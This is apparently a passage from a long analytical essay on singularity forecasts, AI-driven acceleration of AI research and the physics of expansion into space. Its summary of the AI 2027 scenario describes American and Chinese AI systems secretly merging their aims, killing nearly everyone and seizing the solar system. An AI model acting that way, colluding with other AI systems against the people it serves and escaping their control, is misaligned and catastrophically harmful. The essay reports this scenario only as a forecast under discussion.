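Hanson, who organised the 1998 debate about Vinge, had described such jumps in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), which fitted a series of exponentials to similar data. By his estimates, the economy doubled about every 224,000 years among hunters, every 909 years among farmers, and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. After another jump of similar size, the economy would double every week or two. This model allows for a threshold without growth becoming infinite. However, it is based on only two earlier transitions, so it provides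 little guidance on whether or when another will come.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the Nobel-winning economist William Nordhaus uses modern data to look for signs that cheap computing could speed up growth across the entire economy. The answer depends on how easily computing can replace other things. If its price halves and people buy more than twice as much of it, its share of spending rises, and the economy's growth rate moves closer to that of computing. If they buy less than twice as much, its share shrinks, and overall growth depends more on slow-growing activities such as nursing and construction. The same reasoning applies to production, where the effect depends on how well computers can replace workers.

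Nordhaus derived several tests from this. If a singularity were near, for example, capital's share of income should be rising and productivity growth should be speeding up. Capital's share had risen, and so had information technology's share of the capital stock, but both were rising too slowly to bring a singularity for many decades. Most of the other tests failed. His data mostly predate large language models, so his negative result applies to the computers of that period, but the tests remain useful because anyone can repeat them.

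The philosopher David Thorstad argues more broadly in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that an intelligence explosion requires sustained growth at an extraordinary rate, and that its supporters have not given enough evidence for it. Ideas usually become harder to find as a field matures. By one estimate, keeping up the growth in the number of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. A process with many steps also tends to slow to the pace of the step that is hardest to improve. Very large increases in computing power have often brought much smaller gains in what computers can do.

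Each of these points applies to Good's 1965 argument, which left out the size of the gains from one machine to the next. They do not show that the gains must be too small. Tools can improve faster than problems get harder, and researchers can try to measure whether this happens in AI research.

### Models of AI improving AI

Recent models concentrate on software, because a laboratory can change its algorithms much faster than it can build chip factories. Suppose a laboratory has a fixed number of computers and AI does all of its research. Let C be the total research it has done so far, and S the efficiency of its software, meaning how much AI work it gets from the same computers. Let r be the number of times S doubles whenever C doubles. Better software means more AI researchers, so C grows in proportion to S:

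dC/dt = aS, where S = C^r

This is the earlier equation with r as the power. When r is 2, growth follows the hyperbola of the doomsday equation. When r is 1, growth is exponential, and when r is below 1, progress continues but each doubling takes longer than the last. The measured value of r already reflects the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so Thorstad's first objection amounts to a claim that r is probably low.

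Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, of the research group Forethought, estimated r at about 1.2 in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 89 percent as long as the one before. If the first took six months, the equation would put efficiency at infinity after about four and a half years. At 0.7, which is also within the plausible range, each doubling would take about a third longer than the last, and there would be no explosion.

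Their full model includes gradual automation and a physical limit on efficiency. They gave a 60 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. Even the second outcome is much slower than the hard takeoff that Vinge feared.

Researchers need computing power to run the experiments that test their ideas, but the simple equation assumes that a laboratory can make up for scarce computers with more or cleverer researchers. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu examined this assumption in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Two versions of their analysis, each based on reasonable assumptions, gave opposite results. In one, researchers and computing power replaced each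 other easily, which would allow an intelligence explosion. In the other, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, the two were hardly interchangeable, so a shortage of computing power would hold progress back.

People who work on these models still disagree widely about how much faster researchers would have to work for AI progress to double. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that they would have to work about five times as fast. By its account, the model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies about eight times, and Anthropic's own statement implies roughly forty.

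Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, shows how a large speed-up in one task can produce a much smaller speed-up overall. Suppose a researcher spends half of each project writing code and the other half on work the project also requires. If AI makes the coding eight times faster, the researcher finishes only about 1.8 times as many projects, and even infinitely fast coding would at most double that number. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions. The limit disappears if AI learns to do the other half of the work.

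### What the laboratories report

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, proposes that companies regularly report how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee that AI, and how they divide their computing power. In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story, gives the share in March as 1 percent. Claude worked with people on more than 90 percent of the research and was not fully autonomous in any part of it. About 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

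The estimate covers who leads the work, not how fast it goes, and a company could hand over a quarter of its research without progressing any faster. METR therefore examined the speed directly, with access to Anthropic's internal data for about eleven weeks. It found that Anthropic's models improved about as much on benchmarks in the year to October 2026 as they had in the previous two years. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. METR's researchers tentatively credited about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

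The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Lorica gives 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Most of the evidence comes from well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and progress on messier work may be slower. Outsiders also cannot check all the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

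In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its index of capabilities had risen steadily, and although AI wrote most of the code, about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed one model's unusually high score to more computing power and investment. The following month, in an interview covered by The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's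 help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

Kavukcuoglu's remark and the October report can both be true if the work is getting harder and AI assistance makes up for that, keeping progress on its old trend. The two companies may also be at different stages. Either way, the evidence for acceleration comes mainly from one company.

A doubled rate of progress is a large effect, but it does not establish an explosion, because a one-off gain from better tools would also produce it, even with r below 1. To identify an explosion, researchers would need to see doubling times keep getting shorter while computing power stayed fixed, but companies have been adding computing power throughout. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an extreme intelligence explosion may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out.

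*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of the recent trend, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and automation is plausibly nearly complete by the end of that year. METR found no obvious bottleneck, which gives this some support. But the extrapolation rests on a few months of data about a share that cannot exceed 100 percent. Such shares usually follow an S-curve, and the last few tasks may be the hardest to automate.

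### Vinge's date

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, a version of his NASA essay, expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Because enthusiasts had spent three decades promising AI within thirty years, he also gave fixed dates, saying he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge predicted in 1993 that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, and the later limit has not yet passed. A window of 25 years is wide, but the forecast was still risky, because someone who expected progress to remain as disappointing as it had been for the previous thirty years would have put the date much later.

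Vinge also named symptoms that people should see as the singularity approaches. Machines would take over higher and higher levels of work, leaving the truly productive part to a shrinking elite. This symptom is visible inside the AI laboratories. Radical ideas would also become commonplace ever faster, and the final step would probably surprise even the researchers involved. METR's finding involved a little of that surprise, since Mowshowitz notes that its team had not expected substantial acceleration.

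Vinge also wrote that if the brain turned out to be far more powerful than most people thought, his forecast would fail and hardware performance would level off early in the 2000s, because nobody could automate the design of better chips. Processor clock speeds did stop rising in about 2005, but manufacturers then used more processors in parallel. Total computing power, the trend Vinge cared about most, kept growing as he had predicted.

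### Kurzweil's dates

Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that machines will reach human-level intelligence by 2029, and he dates the singularity to 2045. His test for 2029 is the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time. Those conversations lasted five minutes, whereas Kurzweil's 2002 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor requires two-hour interviews, which give a judge far more chance to find a weakness.

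Kurzweil's 2005 book laid out the steps to 2029, so readers can check his reasoning as well as his result. He expected supercomputers to match the brain's raw computing power by about 2010, and they did so in 2011 by his estimate of 10^16 calculations per second for the brain. He expected scientists to understand every region of the brain in detail by about 2025 and to build intelligent software from that knowledge. They are still nowhere near that level of understanding. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons to the human brain's 86 billion. Engineers instead produced fluent conversation by training large networks on text. Kurzweil was close on the growth of hardware and on the date, but wrong about how engineers would develop the software.

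Kurzweil's forecasts about the body and the physical world have done worse. In 2003, James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, said that within fifty years drugs would let people eat freely without gaining weight. Kurzweil replied that they would come in five to ten years, but none had arrived by 2013. In the book, he also expects that in the 2020s nanotechnology will make almost any physical product from cheap raw materials. Information technology improves with each new chip or program, but a drug has to go through years of trials in patients. The weaker record on physical technology matters for expansion into space, which depends on building things.

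In a 2010 review of his own record, Kurzweil counted 86 percent of 147 predictions for 2009 as correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, asked volunteers to judge Kurzweil's predictions for the same year independently, and they rated a little over 40 percent true or weakly true. When Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with 105 predictions for 2019, volunteers rated about a quarter true or weakly true and more than half plainly false.

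Many of Kurzweil's failed predictions were too early rather than misconceived, and a forecaster who makes detailed claims that nobody else expects can be wrong more than half the time and still be informative. But the audits give good reason to distrust his exact dates, especially the distant ones. His forecast for 2029 looked extreme when he made it and no longer does, but that does not necessarily make his forecast for 2045 reliable.

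Experts' forecasts have been unstable too. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Their combined answers gave a 50 percent chance that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When researchers were asked the same question a year earlier, the date was 2060. When the 2023 survey asked instead about the automation of every occupation, the date was 2116, although the two questions describe nearly the same situation. The researchers evidently had no settled view of what was coming. Their answers also predate the systems that now lead part of Anthropic's research.

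### What would count as crossing

Vinge's definition requires intelligence greater than human to be driving progress. According to Anthropic's figures, people still lead most of the research at the company that reports the strongest acceleration, so the threshold does not appear to have been crossed by the autumn of 2026. There is some doubt, because Vinge also counted people and computers so closely connected that the combination is superhuman. A few thousand employees directing 30,000 agents might one day qualify without any single machine becoming autonomous. Vinge would presumably judge by the results, and twice the earlier pace is well short of the "exponential runaway" he expected.

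Kurzweil's singularity is a period of very fast change, with no exact starting point. The closest thing to a test is his calculation for 2045, when he expects the computing power added in a single year to reach a billion times that of all human brains, or about 10^35 calculations per second. At the end of 2025, judging by chip sales, the world's AI chips could perform on the order of 10^22 operations per second. Closing that 10^13-fold gap by 2045 would require computing power to grow about 4.5-fold every year. The research group Epoch AI puts recent growth closer to threefold. At that rate, the world would reach Kurzweil's figure in the early 2050s, if chip factories and power stations could expand for that long.

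## Calculations of how far and how fast a superintelligent civilisation could spread

In Kurzweil's account, a civilisation leaves the solar system when its computers have nearly filled it. Most later writers start from an earlier stage, when machines can build more machines without human help, and calculate how fast the resulting industry could grow and how far its products could travel. Several share Vinge's expectation of an abrupt change within decades, but they agree with Kurzweil that physics allows a forecast of what could follow.

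A short formula connects the threshold to expansion. If a civilisation's use of power grows at a steady rate r, it rises from P₀ to P in a time

t = ln(P/P₀) / r

Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts and the sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26, so the natural logarithm of the ratio is about 31. If energy use grew at 3 percent a year, it would reach the sun's full output in about a thousand years. If machines let industry double every year, this would take 44 years. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) applies this reasoning to a series of limits that ends with the speed of light, where Kurzweil's growth also stalls. In this calculation a singularity only raises the growth rate, so civilisation reaches the same limits sooner.

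### The price of delay

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated the loss from unused starlight. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains 10^13 stars. A planet-sized computer around each star might perform 10^42 operations per second, and a human brain needs about 10^17. The supercluster could therefore run about 10^38 simulated human minds at once. Each century of delay in settling the supercluster would lose that many lives, or about 10^29 per second. If the settlers were biological, with ten billion people around each star, the loss would still exceed 10^13 lives per second.

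Bostrom cites Kurzweil among his sources for the brain's computing power and, like Kurzweil, values a star by the calculations it could support. He cites Vinge for the singularity, which he mentions as one way people alive today might survive long enough to benefit from settling space.

Bostrom concluded from these numbers that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than expanding quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would reduce what a civilisation could achieve by at most about 1 percent. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of more than ten million years. This argument assumes that the goal is as many good lives as possible, whoever lives them. Someone who cares only about people who exist now, or who will exist in any case, has more reason to hurry, since everyone now alive would die before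 settlement began if the delay were long.

### Dismantling Mercury

Bostrom assumed that settlers could reach other stars. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how they might do it, and extended the project to other galaxies. They used exploratory engineering, which looks for designs that known physics allows and that future engineers could plausibly build. A successful design shows that the project is physically possible, but not whether or when anyone will attempt it. Armstrong and Sandberg say that checking a machine against physics is much easier than estimating when, how or whether anyone could build it.

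Armstrong and Sandberg make two assumptions about technology. The first is that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature. Bacteria copy themselves and brains think, so engineers should have self-copying machines and artificial intelligence within the next few thousand years. The second is that people can automate any task that can be performed. Armstrong and Sandberg don't mention a singularity in either assumption, and they cite neither Vinge nor Kurzweil. But they take for granted an industry that runs without people, which most writers expect a singularity to provide.

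The plan begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Machines use the power to dig up the planet, throw the material into space and turn it into thin mirrors that orbit the sun. The mirrors concentrate sunlight on generators, which beam power back to Mercury so the machines can dig faster. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere as wide as the planet's orbit, would make a layer equivalent to half a millimetre of iron.

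Armstrong and Sandberg assume that collectors turn a third of the sunlight into usable power, that a tenth of this power lifts material off Mercury, and that each batch takes five years to become working collectors. Lifting a kilogram takes about nine million joules. On these figures, a square kilometre of collectors lifts about a million tonnes a year, half of it usable, which is enough for another 135 square kilometres. The swarm grows more than a hundredfold every five years and dismantles Mercury in 31 years, removing most of it in the last four.

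Because the growth is exponential, large errors in these figures change the total time only moderately. If each batch took ten years instead of five, the job would take a little less than twice as long. If a hundredth of the power went into lifting instead of a tenth, it would take about two-thirds longer.

Full automation matters far more, because if even a millionth of the swarm's mass had to come from Earth, perhaps as computer chips, people would have to launch more than 100 trillion tonnes.

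Heat is also a serious problem for the schedule. Armstrong and Sandberg mention the difficulty of cooling Mercury's core but do not calculate its effect. Taking the planet apart requires 1.8 × 10^30 joules. If machines did this in four years and only a tenth of that energy ended up as heat at the surface, the ground would reach about 4,000°C, hot enough to boil iron. Without enormous extra radiators, the work would have to take more than a thousand years to keep the ground below about 700°C.

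The builders could avoid most of this by building a smaller swarm. One a thousandth of the size would need a thousandth of the material and could still power the intergalactic launches described below within about eight months. They could also mine asteroids, which are already in many pieces and can shed heat more easily. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a rerun of the Mercury model with asteroids as a source of material and refining included. The post's estimate for a full swarm is 20 to 60 years, but the model is unpublished, so outsiders cannot check it.

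Estimates of a swarm's mass also vary widely. *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026) follows Freeman Dyson's original 1960 proposal and assumes that a standard swarm weighs about as much as Jupiter, more than 10,000 times the mass of Armstrong and Sandberg's mirrors. Taking Jupiter apart would use the sun's entire output for well over a century, even with no losses. The 31-year figure therefore applies only to a swarm of very thin mirrors.

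### A probe that can stop

Once the civilisation has power, it needs probes to send. Armstrong and Sandberg distinguish the replicator, which lands and makes copies, from the whole probe, which also carries a rocket for stopping. They assume a replicator of 30 grams, including its artificial intelligence and manipulator arms. Data storage is no obstacle, since a gram of diamond with its carbon isotopes arranged as bits could hold roughly all the world's data as of 2013 and the contents of every brain in Britain. They model the replicator's other functions on an acorn, which weighs a gram or more and builds a large solar-powered structure from its surroundings.

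An acorn, however, grows in soil, with air and water, on a planet where its ancestors evolved. The replicator has to land on an asteroid, extract metals and eventually build launchers. Armstrong and Sandberg's upper limit for its mass is 500 tonnes, the mass of the replicator in a probe that Robert Freitas designed in 1980. That probe would have taken 500 years to copy itself.

The launcher stays at home, so the probe carries fuel only for braking. The relativistic rocket equation gives the amount:

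Δv = c tanh[(u/c) ln(m₀/m₁)]

Here Δv is the speed the probe must lose, c is the speed of light, u is the effective speed of the exhaust, and m₀ and m₁ are the masses before and after braking. For a fission rocket, Armstrong and Sandberg put u at about 4 percent of the speed of light. To stop from half the speed of light, the rocket must begin braking with about a million times the mass of its payload, or 31 tonnes for a 30-gram replicator, which they round up to 35 tonnes.

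The table gives their results. The times are how long a complete swarm would have to collect sunlight to launch every probe.

| | Fission | Fusion | Antimatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch speed, as a share of light speed | 50% | 80% | 99% |
| Launch mass with a 30-gram replicator | 35 tonnes | 15 tonnes | 5 kg |
| Galaxies within reach | 116 million | 762 million | 4.1 billion |
| Probes sent to each galaxy | 2 | 2 | 40 |
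| Collecting time, 30-gram replicator | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Collecting time, 500-tonne replicator | 938 years | 11,400 years | 4,390 years |

The fission version, which looks the most conservative, has a problem at the end of the journey. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the engine gradually feeds its own structure into the exhaust until only the replicator remains. But a nuclear chain reaction needs a minimum amount of fuel, about 50 kilograms for a bare sphere of uranium-235. Reflectors and other materials reduce this a good deal, but not to a few grams. If the engine stopped with one kilogram left, the probe would still be moving at about 14 percent of the speed of light.

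A 500-tonne replicator leaves plenty of room for a reactor, but each probe would then weigh about 500 million tonnes at launch, nearly all of it uranium. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that Mercury contains about 3 × 10^15 kilograms of uranium, enough to fuel about 6,000 such probes, but their plan requires 230 million. The other two engines, fusion and antimatter, are further from anything people have built. No one has flown a fusion rocket, and physicists have made only billionths of a gram of antimatter.

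These difficulties affect the design more than the principle. For example, a probe might brake against a galaxy's magnetic field, an option Armstrong and Sandberg left out to be cautious. And 6,000 probes would be a substantial start if each could build more on arrival.

### Six hours of sunlight

In most earlier models, settlers hop from star to star and pause at each one to gather resources. In Armstrong and Sandberg's model, probes instead travel directly to every galaxy they can reach. Once a probe is coasting, a farther target takes more time but hardly any more energy. Each probe that arrives builds a swarm of its own and sends copies to the stars of its new galaxy, so two or three generations of probes are enough to reach nearly every star.

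The six hours in the title refer to the fusion version, which needs 1.4 × 10^30 joules, the most energy of the three versions with a 30-gram replicator. That is more than two billion years of humanity's present energy use, but a complete swarm would collect it in six hours, even if two-thirds of the sunlight and half of the launch energy were lost.

Armstrong and Sandberg say little about the launcher. They suggest electromagnetic guns, lasers or particle beams, and assume that half of the energy reaches the probe. An electromagnetic gun accelerating probes at a million times Earth's gravity would need a barrel about 1.4 million kilometres long to reach half the speed of light. Lasers need no barrel, but they have to stay focused on a small target over a very long distance. No physical law rules out either method, but the 50% efficiency is a guess.

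### Dust

At these speeds a grain of dust can destroy a probe. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a probe could survive an impact with the energy of a grenade. At 99 percent of the speed of light, a grain weighing about 1.5 billionths of a gram is enough to exceed that. If the probe has a cross-section A, travels a distance d, and meets dangerous grains at a density ρ, the number of probes needed for one to arrive is about

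R = exp(dAρ)

For the farthest galaxies the exponent is about 3.4, so roughly one probe in 31 arrives. Armstrong and Sandberg would send 40 to each galaxy. This exponent is for a probe folded to a cross-section of one square centimetre. At the density of water, even the 5-kilogram antimatter probe would then have to be 50 metres long.

The number of probes needed grows exponentially with the amount of dust. With ten times as much dust, the exponent would be 34, and a civilisation would have to send hundreds of trillions of probes to each of the farthest galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg consider dust and rocket efficiency the weakest parts of their design, and accept that ten times as many large grains would make it difficult to leave our own group of galaxies. Slower probes are much safer, because only heavier and rarer grains can destroy them.

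Gas and dust are far denser inside a galaxy than between galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore concede that a direct launch from the sun may not work, and suggest building staging posts outside the Milky Way first.

The next table separates the parts of the plan that rest on known physics from those that depend on future machines.

| Step | Known physics | Assumption about machines |
|---|---|---|
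| Building the swarm | The energy of sunlight and the energy needed to lift material off Mercury | Mining, refining, construction and repair all run without people |
| Copying | Living things make copies of themselves from raw materials | A 30-gram machine can do it on an asteroid |
| Launching | Electric fields, magnetic fields and light can accelerate objects | Half of the energy reaches the probe, even near the speed of light |
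| Braking | The rocket equation and the energy in nuclear fuel or antimatter | A very small engine works after an extremely long flight and consumes itself |
| Arriving | The energy of collisions and the expansion of the universe | Folded probes repair minor damage and start work unaided |

### How much of the universe remains within reach

As far as anyone knows, the expansion of space limits how far even a superintelligent civilisation could spread. The expansion is speeding up, and under the standard cosmological model, distances between unbound groups of galaxies will eventually double about every 12 billion years. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculated that light leaving Earth today can reach only galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light-years.

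People can observe regions that are now 46.4 billion light-years away because the light they see left those regions when they were much closer. The reachable sphere has less than 5 percent of the volume of the observable one. Similarly, an earlier paper, *A Map of the Universe*, estimates that our radio signals will eventually pass about 2 × 10^21 stars, out of roughly 6 × 10^22 in the observable universe.

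This small share is the most that Kurzweil's sixth epoch could fill without faster-than-light travel, but Ord estimates that it still contains about 20 billion galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies.

Ord shows that a craft keeping up a steady fraction of light speed can reach that fraction of the distance light can, so at half the speed of light it can reach an eighth of the volume. But a coasting probe gradually loses speed relative to the galaxies it passes, because the universe is expanding. Very fast probes still do best flying directly, but slower ones get farther by stopping along the way to launch again at full speed. Armstrong and Sandberg's fission probe gets only about 4 billion light-years if it is launched once and left to coast, while a series of probes with stops could get about 8 billion, a distance that takes in roughly eight times as many galaxies.

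The reachable region also shrinks over time. Each year about three galaxies move permanently out of reach, but this is only about one part in five billion of the total, so it is a weak argument for leaving at once. A delay of a million years would lose 0.02 percent of the reachable galaxies, and a delay of a billion years would lose about 20 percent. After about 150 billion years, settlers could travel only within the Local Group, the 55 or so galaxies bound together by gravity that include the Milky Way.

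Ord concludes that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it improved the speed of the ships, the chance of success or the quality of what the settlers achieved by even one part in five billion. By his figures, a delay of about 50 million years would put 1 percent of the galaxies out of reach. His conclusion agrees with Bostrom's claim that safety matters more than speed, and it doesn't depend on how many lives each star could support.

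Ord warns that these limits depend on the universe's expansion continuing to accelerate. In 2024 and 2025, researchers using the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument in Arizona published measurements hinting that the cause of the acceleration is weakening. If it is, the limits might move outward or disappear, and a civilisation would then have even less reason to hurry.

### Machines that have to last

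Settlers travelling at the speed of light would reach half of the accessible galaxies within 30 billion years and 99 percent within 100 billion. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that if a probe can stay inert long enough to reach another star, it can probably stay inert long enough to reach another galaxy. But the risk of failure grows with the length of the trip. A probe with a one in a thousand chance of failing in any million years would almost certainly survive a trip to the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away, but its chance of lasting ten billion years would be about one in 22,000.

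Probes that stop to repair and copy themselves avoid long periods without repair, but each new generation is a chance for errors or new aims to enter. Ord worries that a civilisation's values could drift so far that it would be fairer to say something else had replaced it. Armstrong and Sandberg's direct flights limit drift by keeping the number of generations to two or three, but they require the longest periods without repair. Nobody has data on machines operating for anywhere near that long.

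The swarm at home needs maintenance as well. *Ground to Dust* (2025), by the astronomer Brian Lacki, describes how collectors that stop steering begin to collide, producing fragments that destroy others. *Dust to Dust* (2026) concludes that a dense swarm left on random orbits would destroy itself immediately. Robots could keep the collectors apart, but *Ground to Dust* points out that steering normally uses propellant, which would eventually use up the swarm's mass. Recycling would also lose some material, because sunlight blows the finest dust out of the system. Lacki also wonders whether self-copying repair machines might evolve to ignore the swarm and let it fall apart.

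*Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (2026) is more encouraging. It finds arrangements of large reflecting discs that are stable without active control, and suggests stacking orbits in parallel planes so they do not cross. Armstrong and Sandberg also assumed careful steering from the start. For the launches, the swarm needs to last only through a few decades of construction and a short period of use. The collision studies' findings are therefore a bigger problem for a civilisation that plans to live on its star's full output for millions of years than for one that wants to send probes.

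### Motives and claims

These calculations don't give a civilisation a reason to spread. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) suggests that exponential growth may not last in intelligent civilisations, just as it has not lasted in many human societies. A civilisation that stopped growing early might never build a swarm. But Armstrong and Sandberg's plan needs only a few decades of rapid growth, so a civilisation could launch its probes and then stop growing.

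As in Hanson's argument about selection, one determined group would be enough to start the expansion. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that enthusiasts, religious groups or people escaping oppression might leave on their own once energy was cheap enough. Rulers who wanted to prevent this might send "police probes" ahead of these groups, even if they had no other use for distant galaxies. A civilisation content to leave the universe empty might still occupy it for fear that another would do so first, though this motive is weaker if it believes it is alone.

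*AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025, relies on the motive that Omohundro described. A note to one of its two endings gives the machines' reason for colonising space as "For the resources." In this ending, artificial intelligences from the United States and China secretly combine their aims, kill nearly everyone in mid-2030 and send robots across the solar system, so the survival claim comes true but expansion continues. By 2035 they have put trillions of tons of planetary material into rings of satellites around the sun. They later launch self-replicating probes, according to a summary of the scenario.

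In the other ending, people survive and the rockets start launching around 2030. Two years earlier, the American and Chinese systems negotiate property rights to space, and the American system gets most of space because its side is stronger.

The forecasters take Good's feedback loop and Vinge's concern about competition, and add dates as Kurzweil did. They expect an independent robot economy to double in about a year, while Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm doubles in under nine months. The satellite rings are also modest by comparison. A trillion tonnes of Armstrong and Sandberg's thin mirrors would catch about 13 times as much sunlight as the Earth does, but would make up less than a hundred-millionth of a full swarm. The rings are therefore physically possible, but the date is doubtful. The forecasters' median estimates for the arrival of such machines ranged from 2028 to 2035, and they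 say their uncertainty grows substantially after 2026, when AI begins to speed up AI research.

In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosophers Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse treat claims on space as a political decision that could come soon after the first industry beyond Earth. They estimate that sending ten billion one-kilogram probes at 99 percent of the speed of light would take less than a minute of the sun's output. The arithmetic is right, since the energy needed is about 14 seconds of that output. But their estimate assumes one probe per galaxy, with no losses and no fuel for stopping. Armstrong and Sandberg's calculation for probes without rockets gives 24 minutes, mainly because it allows for dust and wasted energy. Those probes can stop only at galaxies so distant that the expansion of space has slowed them greatly by the time they arrive.

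MacAskill and Moorhouse are more concerned with who goes first. A country or company with a temporary lead could take resources in the solar system and make its lead permanent without attacking anyone. They also think settled star systems may be easier to defend than to attack, in which case the original division would last indefinitely. In the model from the forum post on three stages of competition, a rival who starts four years late has to invest about 80 times as much to catch up. The leader could also build closer to the sun and shade everyone else's collectors.

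A commenter on the post replies that companies now working on space mining and power transmission are as far from a self-copying factory in deep space as a medieval blacksmith is from a modern battery plant. Closing that gap quickly would take a programme larger than Apollo, which could hardly stay secret. This is a good objection to a sudden takeover by a small company with today's technology, but it has less force if superintelligent machines do the engineering, as MacAskill and Moorhouse envisage.

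They suggest an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the solar system, at least for a time or without wide approval. People could then use superintelligent advice to decide how to share space before anyone made the decision irreversible. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* adds that such restrictions could take effect only if an intelligence explosion had begun. Ord's figures support the proposal, since humanity would lose a negligible share of the reachable galaxies even if it spent a thousand years on discussion. But they apply to a civilisation whose members all leave at the same time. A group that waits while its rival leaves could lose nearly everything, so each side would need to know that the other was waiting too.

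Checking that nobody was preparing to launch a probe would be fairly easy at first. Launching one of Armstrong and Sandberg's fission probes takes about as much energy as the whole world now uses in nine months, and nobody could gather that much unnoticed. Checking would become harder once a Dyson swarm was finished, because the swarm would supply that energy in less than a hundred-thousandth of a second.

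## Whether settling space requires superhuman intelligence

Armstrong and Sandberg's plan to dismantle Mercury starts with machines that mine, build and copy themselves without human help. According to the capability claim, only a superintelligence could get a civilisation to that point. Whether settling space requires superhuman intelligence depends on the goal, because a self-sufficient human settlement, an industry that grows across the solar system and a voyage to another star have different requirements.

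### A settlement that could outlive the Earth

Like Vinge, the rocket company SpaceX wants settlements that would outlast a disaster on Earth. In the prospectus for its initial public offering, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company says it does not want humans to share the fate of the dinosaurs.

In *A City on Mars* (2023), the biologist Kelly Weinersmith and the cartoonist Zach Weinersmith advise people to wait before settling space, though they had set out to write an enthusiastic guide to it. They argue that very little is known about living away from Earth. Several hundred people have been to orbit, but the longest single stay was 437 days, and no one has spent more than about three days in the Moon's gravity or any time in Mars's. They propose doing the missing research first, over decades, and then sending a large group at once.

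Radiation is probably the easiest of the problems to solve on the Martian surface. Based on the Curiosity rover's measurements, an unshielded person there would reach NASA's career radiation limit in about two and a half years, but a few metres of soil over the roof would stop most of the radiation. Travellers are harder to protect during the journey. In 2024 a team led from University College London reported lasting kidney damage in mice exposed to about as much simulated cosmic radiation as a return trip to Mars would involve. The mice received the dose far faster than travellers would, so the result points to a risk but doesn't predict how much damage travellers would suffer.

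Engineers have come close to recycling all the air and water a crew needs, but not to producing all its food. The International Space Station recovers about 98 percent of its water, while nearly all its food comes from Earth. In 1991, eight people began a two-year stay sealed inside Biosphere 2, a greenhouse in Arizona covering more than a hectare. Soil microbes used up so much oxygen that the managers had to pump more in. A Beijing experiment called Lunar Palace 1 did better in 2017 and 2018, when crews of four lived in it for a total of 370 days and recycled about 98 percent of their materials.

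Reproduction is the largest gap in the evidence. Japanese researchers have grown mouse embryos on the space station for four days, but no mammal is known to have been conceived, carried and born in space. A superintelligence might design better experiments, but a child would still take about twenty years to grow up in Martian gravity. A superintelligence could avoid that wait only by working out from theory how a body develops there, and there is no way yet to know whether that is possible.

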